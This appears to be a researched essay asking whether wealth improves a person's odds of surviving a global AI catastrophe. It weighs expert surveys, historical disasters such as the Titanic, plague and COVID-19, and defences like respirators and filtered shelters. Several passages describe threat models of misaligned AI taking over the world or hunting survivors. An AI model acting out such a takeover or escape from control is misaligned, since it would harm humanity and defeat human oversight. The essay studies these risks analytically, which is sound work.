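# Does Personal Wealth Improve the Odds of Surviving a Global AI Catastrophe?

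## What the question means and which catastrophes are in view

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people using them, cause the deaths of most of humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), has twice touched publicly on whether a rich person would be more likely than an ordinary one to survive such an event. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he had water, batteries, antibiotics, guns, gold, potassium iodide (which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine), Israeli army gas masks and a large piece of land at Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. According to Fortune's 2023 retelling of the interview, the dangers that came up when his friends talked about the end of the world included man-made viruses, AI uprisings and nations fighting over scarce resources. In 2023 the journalist Joanna Stern asked him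 on stage whether he had a bunker because of worry about AI. He said he had "structures" but no bunker, and Business Insider reported that he added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

Both remarks can be right. A gas mask offers some protection against a virus but very little against an opponent that can outthink its owner. The effect of wealth on a person's odds therefore depends on which catastrophe happens, and a few terms help distinguish the possibilities. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all tasks. Misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, and an AI takeover happens if misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world. Extinction is the death of every human, so wealth cannot make a lasting difference to anyone's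 survival in that case.

### Five routes to mass death

Two expert surveys published in 2026 give some idea of how seriously people in the field take the various routes, though both included harms far smaller than the death of most of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) polled 272 experts over three anonymous rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. It counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or brought down democracy worldwide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and practised forecasters about a still smaller event, one killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such an event by 2050 at 62%.

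An engineered pandemic would begin with a pathogen made by an AI system or by people using AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, named "very nasty viruses" among the ways AI could kill everyone, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). But Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, said a pathogen designed this way would more likely fail than work, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

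Power, trade and food supply could also fail for so long after AI-driven attacks that most people would run out of food and clean water. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as the expected sources of a harmful event.

Third, AI could make a war between major powers more likely or more deadly. The same respondents ranked military systems next. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on large-scale AI risks, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already let AI choose whom to kill in war. The experts Saeri and colleagues polled gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks, a category broad enough to include pandemics, infrastructure attacks and war.

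A small group of people might use AI against everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, workers and officials, but a group whose machines did all that work could kill the rest of the population or let them starve. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-driven concentration of power at 18% over the same years. This figure is weak evidence about mass killing, because the survey described the risk mainly as unfair distribution and growing inequality.

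In an AI takeover, people might die because the AI killed them, or because industrial expansion, the spread of AI-run factories, mines and power plants, crowded out the conditions humans need. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study saw a 9% chance that misaligned AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, and a 17% chance if they did not. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

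None of these figures is the chance that AI kills most of humanity. The closest estimate comes from another question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work.

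The group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% from the December 2024 round. In the 2023 round the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about a tenth of the people contacted in the 2024 round replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, one of those companies, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

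The AI Impacts figure is hard to use here because it includes "disempowerment". *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates extinction and near-extinction from a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, and from a loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people much of their private freedom. People living under AI rule have survived, so some of what the researchers were worried about is not an AI catastrophe. Hinton, who called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained to Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove. That seems a fair complaint about the precision of such estimates, but it is a poor reason to set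 the chance at zero.

### Too small, too large and in between

Ten years before these surveys, the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked which catastrophes leave any room for preparation. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) examines refuges, places designed or suited to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe. In Beckstead's view, building one is a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover in a way that survivors outside could not.

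A refuge makes no difference if a disaster is too small or too destructive. Beckstead calls the first kind "underkill" and gives earthquakes and hurricanes as examples, which leave so many people, skills and supplies that nobody needs the refuge. The second kind is "overkill", in which the people in the refuge die too. Beckstead puts runaway AI in this group, along with alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about a forecasting contest, similarly guesses that contestants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it can look for survivors, whereas a nuclear war would spare people in bunkers and on remote islands.

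A refuge might matter in the cases between these extremes, though Beckstead doubts that it would in most of them. An engineered pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples before the people in a refuge became the last ones alive. In a global food crisis or a social collapse, the refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the food left in grain elevators, shops and herds. Its occupants might still gain from being isolated, or from being organised while everyone else was scattered.

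All of this concerns the recovery of civilisation, but the question here is about one person's odds. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government study in which an all-out nuclear war with Russia kills 35–77% of Americans within 30 days, and does not count such a war as a case for refuges, because so many people would survive its immediate effects. Yet a shelter could decide whether a particular American is among the survivors. Similarly, a cellar full of food adds nothing noticeable to the world's supply, but it may keep the family that owns it alive through the winter. The middle group is therefore wider for an individual than it was for Beckstead, and it includes the pandemic, the failure of supplies and the war.

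Overkill still applies unchanged, since someone who dies in the refuge counts as dead either way. But Beckstead spends only a couple of sentences on runaway AI and assumes that it would be hostile. The label fits less well if an AI takeover left some people alive, through indifference or by choice, or if a small human group killed everyone else. A bunker might be useless against such a group, but some rich people could belong to it or be valuable to it.

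### The survival advantage

The survival advantage is a wealthy person's probability of surviving minus an ordinary person's, in percentage points. Since it differs from route to route, the overall figure has to be a weighted sum:

$$A=\sum_i p_i\,(w_i-o_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, comes by route $i$. The wealthy person's chance of surviving on that route is $w_i$, and the ordinary person's is $o_i$. The $p_i$ add up to 1, so a mixed catastrophe, such as a war that also starts a famine, counts under whichever route causes most of the deaths.

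Suppose there are only two routes, a pandemic with probability 40% and a takeover with probability 60%. In the pandemic an ordinary person survives with probability 20% and a wealthy one with probability 50%. In the takeover each has a 1% chance. Every one of these numbers is invented. They give

$$A = 0.4\times(50-20)+0.6\times(1-1)=12 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The ordinary person's overall chance of surviving is 8.6% and the wealthy person's is 20.6%. Wealth more than doubles the chance, but about four in five wealthy people still die.

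The weights matter as much as the gaps. If the takeover's share rises from 60% to 90%, the advantage drops from 12 points to 3, even though money helps just as much in a pandemic as before. Even a shelter that made the wealthy person certain to survive the pandemic would then raise the advantage only to 8 points, because nine in ten catastrophes would be takeovers, in which the shelter is useless. Altman made the same point in his 2023 remark, and it is why the final answer depends so heavily on the argument about AI takeover.

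The formula also assumes that the catastrophe has happened. To get the change in odds over a whole lifetime, its result has to be multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe happens in that time. If that chance is 10% (another invented number), the 12 points become 1.2.

### How rich, and what else comes with it

"Wealthy" covers too wide a range for a single value of $w_i$, so it makes sense to use three levels of wealth and compare people at each level with the same ordinary person, who has a few weeks' expenses in the bank.

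Savings of perhaps several hundred thousand dollars will buy masks, medicines and months of food, and will let a person stop going to work for a while. They will also cover most of Altman's 2016 list, except the land at Big Sur and the means of flying there. A few million dollars can add a second home far from any city, with its own water and power, or space in a private shelter. Billions can buy aircraft, permanent staff and a compound like the one Mark Zuckerberg has been building in Hawaii. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) puts the underground part of that compound at roughly 5,000 square feet. A billionaire may also be able to reach a head of government by phone.

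There is no reason to expect the survival advantage to grow in proportion to wealth. If a cupboard of food and a good mask provide most of the possible protection in a pandemic, someone with comfortable savings is almost as safe as a billionaire. But if survival requires an aircraft and a staffed island, only the billionaire benefits.

Rich people also tend to be healthier than poor people and are likelier to know a doctor or a minister, so a simple comparison of death rates would mix the effects of these advantages with the effect of money. A better test is to imagine giving an ordinary person the money a year before the catastrophe, changing nothing else, and asking how much their odds of survival change. They could buy a remote house in that time, but mostly could not buy good health at sixty or a skill that takes years to learn. Altman's plan to fly to Big Sur requires money for the land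 and the plane. It also requires a pilot, which is less of a problem for him because he loves flying, according to NDTV's *Artificial Shows Sam Altman With Guns. What Are Tech Bros Hiding?*

Location can protect people who have no wealth. Beckstead's list of those especially likely to survive a global catastrophe includes buyers of private shelters, but also submarine crews, who can stay under water for more than 90 days, and uncontacted peoples, who have no money. According to a count that Beckstead cites, Switzerland has room in communal bunkers for its whole population. A Swiss bus driver may therefore have a place underground that a much richer tenant in Manhattan lacks. A table of deaths by income would not show the effect of location if it covered only one city, and would not separate it from the effect of money if it covered the world.

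## How much better the rich survived past disasters

Shipwrecks avoid part of this problem. Everyone aboard is in the same place when the danger begins, the passenger list records who paid for which class, and somebody usually counts the survivors. The Titanic's records are unusually good. The ship hit an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank in two hours and forty minutes. It had lifeboat places for only about half the people on board.

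### First class and third class

According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of those who Survived*, the following shares of the Titanic's passengers survived:

| | Men | Women | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 33% | 97% | 100% | 62% |
| Second class | 8% | 86% | 100% | 41% |
| Third class | 16% | 46% | 34% | 25% |

First-class passengers' survival rate was about 37 percentage points higher than third-class passengers'. The gap was 51 points among women but only 16 among men. Second-class men survived at a lower rate than third-class men, although they had paid more, and a woman in third class was more likely to survive than a man in first.

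Women made up 44% of first-class passengers on the Titanic but only 23% of third-class ones. Since the officers were loading women and children first, this could explain some of the survival gap between the classes. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2009), in *Surviving the Titanic Disaster*, checked this with records of 2,207 people aboard, using a probit regression to separate the effect of class from those of sex and other characteristics. With sex held fixed, a first-class passenger was still about 39 percentage points more likely to survive than a third-class one, and a second-class passenger about 14 points more likely. When they let the effect of class differ between the sexes, they found no reliable difference in survival between men in second and third class.

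Frey and colleagues suggest several ways class could have helped. The lifeboats were close to the first-class cabins. First-class passengers heard about the danger earlier, had more contact with the officers filling the boats, and were used to giving orders to staff. Most people in third class did not know where the boats were or how to reach the upper decks, because there had been no safety drill. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not properly test even the effect of distance from the boats, because cabin locations are known for only about 15% of those aboard and most of that information came from survivors.

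The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into the sinking of the Titanic rejected the charge that third-class passengers were treated unfairly. It attributed their lower survival rate to their reluctance to leave the ship or their baggage, and to the difficulty of getting them up from below. That difficulty was itself an effect of class, because passengers with cheaper tickets had cabins lower in the ship.

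The Titanic also comes fairly close to testing whether giving an ordinary person money in advance would help them survive. An ordinary person who could afford a first-class ticket would have had a cabin near the lifeboats, but not a rich person's lifelong experience of giving orders.

This advantage disappeared three years later, when a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania. The ship sank in 18 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*. A somewhat larger share of those aboard survived than on the Titanic (38.5% against 31.3%), but first-class passengers fared even worse than third-class ones, as The Herald's *Women and children first?* reports. The two ships carried similar passengers, and both captains ordered women and children into the boats first. Frey, Savage and Torgler, in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, think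 people on the Lusitania looked after themselves because they had only minutes to escape, whereas those on the Titanic had hours and observed rank and custom.

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, studied 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. They found no sign that women did better relative to men when a ship sank slowly, which counts against the idea that social customs need time to affect who survives. First-class passengers had an advantage on the ships with data on ticket class. However, none of the paper's eight hypotheses concerned whether that advantage depended on how fast the ship sank, so the idea that wealth needs time to improve survival still rests mainly on two ships, the Titanic and the Lusitania.

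They also found that crew members did well without being rich. In the 16 wrecks other than those two, crew were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. They knew the ship, often had emergency training and were likely to learn early how serious the situation was. On the Titanic, 65% of the deck department survived, slightly more than in first class, compared with 22% of the engine-room department. Deck sailors worked beside the lifeboats, which in effect gave them the most useful advantage of a first-class ticket.

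### Plague, with and without flight

Plague spread slowly enough that people with somewhere to go could leave. In *Living standards and plague in London, 1560–1665*, Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2016) used about 930,000 burial records from London's parishes to see who died. They compared each parish's burials in a plague year with its median for the previous five years. In 1563, 1603, 1625 and 1665, burials across the city were roughly five and a half to six times their usual level, which implies that about a fifth of Londoners died each time.

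In 1563 the central parishes fared worse than the rest of the city. In 1665 deaths there rose only about half as much as in the parishes just outside the walls. Between those years, the rich had become more concentrated in the centre. Tax returns from 1582 show wealthy households in many parts of the city, but by 1638 households in property worth at least £20 a year in rent were strongly concentrated in a central belt. So some of the improvement in the centre may mean that more of its residents were rich, not that being rich had become safer.

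Cummins and colleagues suggest that brick houses kept out rats, that living further from the poor reduced contact with infected people, and that the rich may have been cleaner. But Samuel Pepys, a prosperous naval official, found more than 20 lice on himself in January 1669.

Wealthy parishes may have recorded fewer burials partly because many of the rich had left. A family that went to the country in June would be missing from its parish's burials in August, whether its members lived or died. They had time to leave. A column from CEPR, a network of economists, describes deaths rising first in the poorest parishes in early summer and spreading across the whole city only by late summer. In 1665 plague took about eight weeks to spread through the northern parishes after the first sustained outbreak.

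To a rich Londoner, it hardly matters whether the protection came from a brick house or a coach to Oxfordshire, since money paid for both. But the difference matters a great deal if the whole world is in danger, because fleeing requires a safer place to go.

*A survival analysis of the last great European plagues* (Alfani and Bonetti, 2018) studies Nonantola, a town near Modena in northern Italy from which escape was nearly impossible. Armed guards had blocked the roads out by the time plague arrived in June 1630. According to tax and burial records, 503 of the 3,050 residents studied had died by the end of the year. Families counted as high status if their head had a title such as *messere* (gentleman). A Cox regression compared their risk of dying at any given time with other people's. Their estimated risk was 1.05 times as high in one version of the model and 1.48 times as high in another,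 but neither figure was reliably different from 1.

The data are too thin to show that wealth gave no protection once the rich could not run away. Only 207 people belonged to high-status families, and the range of uncertainty around the lower estimate runs from a risk about a third smaller than other people's to one three-quarters larger. A title is also a rough guide to wealth in a farming town. Alfani and Bonetti can conclude only that any protection was too weak or too irregular to show up among those families.

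Location made a much clearer difference. In Borgo, the crowded quarter where most of the trades were, 31% of residents died. In Castello, the small walled quarter beside it where nearly half the residents had high status, 16% died. Wealth doesn't seem to explain this gap, because the hamlets of Redù and Rubiara had very few titled families and lost only 6–7% of their residents.

At least 75 of the people buried in Nonantola came from families that don't appear in the town's earlier records. They were presumably refugees from the infection in Modena, and the quarantine then shut them in with the disease.

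### Influenza and COVID-19

The influenza of 1918 reached nearly everywhere, so fleeing can explain little of the difference in survival between rich and poor. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality on the basis of vital registry data from the 1918–20 pandemic* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) compared places that had kept good death records. Excess death rates (deaths beyond the usual number) differed more than thirtyfold between populations, and average income accounted for a large part of the variation. Because the study compared populations rather than individuals, it cannot show whether a rich landowner in India was as safe as a clerk in Denmark or faced the same dangers as the people around him.

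In *A socially neutral disease?*, Mamelund (2006) studied individuals in a well-off parish and a poor one in Kristiania (now Oslo). After allowing for age, sex and marital status, he found lower death rates among people in larger apartments and among those in the better-off parish. Other measures of social position, including occupational class, had no reliable independent effect. More rooms would have made it easier to keep the sick apart from the healthy. People in larger apartments may also have had better food and someone at home to nurse them, which mattered when doctors had no drug that worked against the virus.

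The best COVID-19 evidence on this question comes from linked official records. *The income gradient in mortality during the Covid-19 crisis* (Decoster, Minten and Spinnewijn, 2020) used data on the whole population of Belgium during the first wave, from March to May 2020. It found excess deaths only among people aged 65 and over, and in that group the excess in the poorest tenth by income was more than twice that in the richest tenth.

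Poorer old people in Belgium die at much higher rates than richer ones in ordinary years too. In proportional terms, the income gap in deaths from all causes was only slightly steeper during the first wave of Covid-19 than before it, so the virus mostly enlarged an existing difference. Working from home cannot have been the main reason for the gap, since nearly all the excess deaths were among people of retirement age. Better health built up over decades is a more likely reason, and a person who received a fortune in 2019 could not have bought much of that by March 2020.

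### When wealth was a danger

Rich people sometimes used their advantages badly. In Carmagnola, a small city near Turin, the plague of 1630 killed roughly a quarter of the population. The authorities sent infected people, usually with their households, to an isolation hospital outside the walls. Richer families apparently used their influence to keep relatives at home, and those who did go tended to arrive on different days. Among infected people in the hospital, the poorest had the best chance of surviving. They had regular food, clean water and probably more space than at home, while the rich may have come too late for care to help.

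The first two people Carmagnola put in charge of its plague defences were its two richest men. One died, along with his wife and two servants. He could have afforded to leave, but his position gave him a reason to stay.

When people kill deliberately, however, wealth can make someone a target. In 1930 and 1931 the Soviet government deported about 1.8 million peasants as "kulaks", its word for supposedly rich farmers. Hundreds of thousands of them died from hunger, cold and disease in the remote settlements where it sent them. Many had owned only slightly more than their neighbours. Some better-off peasants anticipated the danger, sold their animals and moved to a town before officials came for them.

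The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took Cambodia's capital in April 1975, emptied the cities and abolished money. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died under its rule from execution, starvation, overwork and disease. Former officials, educated people and city-dwellers were in particular danger. A merchant who had moved his family and savings to France before the takeover was safe, but one who stayed lost his savings and had to hide his former occupation because having been wealthy could now endanger him.

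These cases suggest that wealth could lower a person's odds of survival. This could happen if a human group with AI-run forces set out to destroy an existing elite, or if ordinary people turned on owners they blamed for the disaster. A large fortune is harder to hide than a small one, and many strangers know a billionaire's face and houses.

### Which advantages would carry over

Wealth helped in these disasters because richer people were closer to safety, learned of the danger sooner, could leave, had room to stay apart from others, and had better care or better health beforehand. Each of these advantages could help again in an AI catastrophe, but they worked in the past because much of the world was still functioning.

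Wealth helped people survive these disasters partly because others could still rescue or supply them. A seat in one of the Titanic's lifeboats was valuable because another ship, the Carpathia, arrived within hours. Without it, the passengers would have been adrift in the North Atlantic, on water at about 2°C, with very little to eat or drink. Londoners who fled the plague needed farms that still produced food, carters who still accepted their money, and a city to return to. People could stay at home during COVID-19 because others kept the power stations running and the shops full. In a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, a rich person might survive the first danger but then get no help from anyone else.

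Money also kept its value in these disasters, except where a government tried to abolish it. A first-class passenger from the Titanic who reached New York still had his bank account, and a merchant who returned to London in the winter of 1665, as the plague eased, could hire new servants. Money might not keep its value in an AI catastrophe, so an advantage that depends on paying people every week is less certain than one already bought, such as a mask or a house with its own well.

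The main difference between a hostile AI and the shipwrecks or epidemics is that no intelligent opponent was searching for survivors in those disasters. Plague reached a country house only if people, animals or goods carried it there. The Soviet and Cambodian governments did search for people. Likely victims who escaped usually did so by leaving the government's territory or getting out of the category it was targeting. A hostile AI with power over the whole world might leave neither option.

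This suggests that the historical gaps are useful mainly for catastrophes that resemble the events in which they were measured. A slow pandemic with unaffected regions is fairly similar to London in 1665. One that broke out in many cities at once would be more like Nonantola, where the roads were already closed. A war might give some people hours to move and others minutes, as the sinkings of the two liners did. None of the measured gaps gives even a rough number for an AI takeover.

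### Ten times as likely to survive, and still likely to die

Even where a historical gap does apply, it can be described as a relative advantage, which is a ratio (such as being twice as likely to survive), or as a survival advantage, which is the absolute difference in the chance of survival. The two can give very different impressions.

Suppose a catastrophe kills 999 of every 1,000 ordinary people and 990 of every 1,000 rich people. The rich are then ten times as likely to survive, with a 1% chance instead of 0.1%. But that is an advantage of only 0.9 percentage points. Wealth saves nine of every 1,000 rich people, and 99% of the rich still die.

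The arithmetic is simple. If a rich person's chance of surviving is $r$ times an ordinary person's chance $o$, the survival advantage is

$$A=(r-1)\,o.$$

When very few ordinary people survive a disaster, the rich gain only a few percentage points in their chance of survival unless they are many times as likely to survive. On the Titanic, first-class passengers were about 2.5 times as likely to survive as third-class ones, a gap of 37 percentage points. If that ratio held in a catastrophe that 1% of ordinary people survived, 2.5% of the rich would survive, a gap of 1.5 points.

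There is a catch, however. The Titanic figures also mean that first-class passengers had half the risk of dying (38% against 75%). If wealth multiplies the risk of death by a fraction $k$, the survival advantage is

$$A=(1-k)(1-o),$$

and this gets larger as more ordinary people die. Halving a 99% risk of death leaves 49.5%, so about half the rich would survive and the advantage would be 49.5 points. The same shipwreck therefore gives an advantage of either 1.5 points or nearly 50, depending on which ratio one carries over.

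Which formula is more realistic depends on how the protection works. The second fits a sealed, well-stocked house that the danger never reaches, which may keep its occupants alive however many people die elsewhere. If half of the rich have such a house and it works, their risk falls by about half. The first formula fits better when the danger reaches everybody and money only slightly improves a person's chances, for example by paying for a doctor who has no effective treatment. Many kinds of protection would follow the second formula up to a certain severity and then fail all at once, as a shelter does when its air supply stops.

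Past disasters tell us little about that point of failure. None of the epidemics described here killed close to 99% of a population. Among the wrecks that Elinder and Erixson studied, the highest death rate was about 93%, on the Philippine ferry Princess of the Stars in 2008. Every ship in their sample had at least 41 survivors. If everyone on a ship had died, there would have been no difference in survival between first and third class.

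## Protection against an engineered pandemic

Equipment seems more likely to save an individual in an engineered pandemic than in any other kind of AI catastrophe. A pathogen has to enter the body to cause harm, usually through the lungs, and it can't pass through a solid wall or a good enough filter. It also can't target survivors by itself, although someone could deliberately send it to a place where people are hiding.

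Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the defender's advantage to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours with a thought experiment. If one person sits in a box and an attacker and a defender can each release anything into it, the attacker probably wins. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only one of them, the defender can build a wall and save the other nine. He thinks the real world is more like the ten boxes, because people are spread out and it is hard to get anything physical to all of them.

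A wall or filter also works regardless of what the pathogen does inside the body, but vaccines and drugs may not. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) argues that medical defences that usually work against natural diseases would fail against a competent attacker who could see them and design around them. Vaccines and drugs are also slow to develop. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that the COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, while the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. He sees masks and clean buildings as a way to keep people alive until a treatment exists, when political access might decide who gets it early.

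Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to help attackers faster than anyone can build physical defences, and think engineered pathogens could be worse than any natural one. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* takes a middle position, arguing that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones from nothing. The disagreement greatly affects estimates of how likely such a pandemic is, but it matters less for choosing a mask, because a filter catches particles whether or not the virus inside them is new.

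The defender's advantage shrinks if an intelligent attacker stays involved. Snyder-Beattie's plan assumes that someone stops the attacks after they begin. He concedes that an AI might add cyberattacks or drones to a biological attack, as happens in the darker ending of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*. The estimates below are for a pathogen on its own.

### A mask for about $50

The cheapest good defence is an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie brought one to the interview and estimated its protection factor at about 100. A protection factor is how many times a mask or shelter reduces the particles a person breathes in, so a factor of 100 removes 99%. He said he could wear the mask for six months without changing the filters and store it for 20 years. His interviewer had paid about $50 for one.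 Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that a cheaper design and mass production could cut the price to $10.

Other estimates of storage life are shorter. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the facepieces of these masks often last ten years and the filters usually last five, so an owner who wants to rely on one would need to budget for new filters. The masks typically cost $20–40.

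Disposable N95 masks cost about a dollar, but they often leak around the edges when people reuse them. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, cites an analysis that found them inadequate for indoor workers in a pandemic as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. It recommends elastomeric masks or something stronger for those conditions.

Some newer elastomeric masks also filter the air their wearers breathe out. If a sick person and a healthy person both wear one, each mask removes 99% of the particles, for a combined protection factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles. A mask therefore protects its wearer much better if everyone else wears one too.

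The main difficulty with a respirator is keeping it on. A beard breaks the seal, condensation builds up inside, and the wearer cannot eat or drink through it. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had never worn one for a full working week. The eyes are a smaller problem because their surface area is about 10,000 times smaller than that of the lungs, and goggles or a face shield can cover them.

### How much a protection factor is worth

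Let $d$ be the number of infectious doses a person can expect to inhale, where one dose is enough to start an infection. If doses arrive randomly and independently, the chance of inhaling none is $e^{-d}$. The chance of infection is therefore

$$P=1-e^{-d}.$$

A mask with protection factor $F$ reduces the expected dose $d$ to $d/F$. Someone who would inhale ten doses while looking after a sick relative without a mask would almost certainly be infected. A protection factor of 100 reduces the expected dose to 0.1 and the chance of infection to about 9.5%, and a factor of 100,000 reduces the chance to about 0.01%.

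The results look very different if the exposure is a hundred times greater:

| Protection factor | Infection risk at 10 doses | Infection risk at 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Against exposure to ten doses, a $50 mask cuts the risk of infection by about 90 percentage points, and far better equipment can remove only the remaining 9.5. Against 1,000 doses, the $50 mask is almost useless, but the better equipment still helps. Exposure to ten doses a day would add up to 1,000 in 100 days. At that rate, someone who always wore a factor-100 mask would have a 50% chance of infection after one week and a 95% chance after a month.

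Staying away from other people lowers $d$ regardless of the mask. Someone who goes out a tenth as often inhales about a tenth as many doses, which helps as much as a mask ten times better. Savings could therefore protect people by letting them stop going to work.

It isn't safe to assume a protection factor of 100 for everyone. US workplace rules assign elastomeric half-masks a factor of only 10, which Berkeley Lab defines as the protection employers can expect when workers have a proper fit and training. That figure is deliberately cautious, and a good mask on a suitable face can do much better. In the ten-dose example, the risk is 63% with a factor of 10 and 9.5% with a factor of 100.

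Taking the mask off matters even more. If the carer in the example removes a factor-100 mask for 5% of the exposure, the expected dose rises from 0.1 to about 0.6, and the risk from 9.5% to 45%. With a factor-100,000 mask and the same lapse, the risk is still 39%, so an expensive mask is only slightly better than a cheap one if the wearer takes it off to eat in contaminated air.

The calculation is only a rough guide. Nobody can know $d$ for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, and the same exposure may infect one person and not another. The formula leaves out infection through the eyes, hands, food and water, and it gives the chance of infection, not death. It also treats each exposure as separate, whereas one bad seal can expose the wearer for weeks.

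### Clean air indoors

If a disease spreads only between people, they can safely take off their masks in a home where no one is infected. Snyder-Beattie thinks masks would be the only equipment people needed at first. A pathogen that survived and multiplied outdoors would be much harder to avoid, because it could blow in through a window. For that case, the American research organisation RAND analysed full-body suits and shelters with filtered air at positive pressure.

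Positive pressure means keeping the air inside a building at slightly higher pressure than the air outside. A fan blows filtered outside air into the building, and the pressure rises until air escapes through cracks as fast as it comes in. A particle would have to move against this outward flow to get inside, so the building doesn't need to be perfectly airtight, which would be nearly impossible anyway.

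Laboratories keep mice without working immune systems alive by filtering their air and handling them carefully. David Vetter, an American boy born with a severe immune deficiency, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. These cases show that people and animals can live behind filters for years, though Vetter had a hospital to supply him and a functioning country outside.

It is less certain that ordinary houses could protect the people in them. Snyder-Beattie said that about 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibres that catches very small particles. He added that people might be able to make such filters from household insulation. He said someone still had to test the idea.

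Keeping a whole house at positive pressure is harder than pushing air through a filter. One building specialist who has tested thousands of homes for leaks reports that an older house in the north-eastern United States typically loses about 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute at a test pressure of 50 pascals. He thinks most houses would need about 25 pascals to keep out wind-blown particles. At that pressure, the older house would leak roughly 2,500 cubic feet a minute, but the furnace and air-conditioning fans he describes move only 800–2,000. Many families would have to seal off a few rooms and pressurise only those.

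A house that uses a fan to blow in filtered air and keep pathogens out can lose that protection in strong wind or a power cut. A strong gust can exert more than 100 pascals on a wall, enough to force unfiltered air in through the cracks. If the fan loses power or breaks, air stops flowing outward through them. A battery and a spare fan therefore make the house safer than a slightly better filter would.

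Disinfectant vapour could also help. Snyder-Beattie suggests glycols, the chemicals in theatrical fog, which reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000 in old experiments. He expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, where fresh air keeps replacing the treated air.

### Mirror bacteria

The most extreme proposals are for shelters against mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules have left and right forms, like hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Immune systems evolved to recognise these forms and might miss a bacterium made from the opposite ones. It could then grow in the blood on nutrients that have no left or right form, and cause a fatal infection.

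Plants and animals could be vulnerable for the same reason, so mirror bacteria might persist in soil, forests and dust. Snyder-Beattie compared living in such a world to living without an immune system. He put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at between 10% and 80%. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and nearly all scientists in the field, including most of those who once wanted to make them, now think no one should. He guessed that this agreement had helped lower the chance of mirror bacteria causing human extinction from 1–2% to about 0.25%.

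Antibiotics would be a poor substitute for clean air. Some existing ones would probably still work, but he estimates that all US production could protect only about a tenth of the population, and people might have to take them every day for life. A rich family could buy a large supply, but it would eventually run out or expire.

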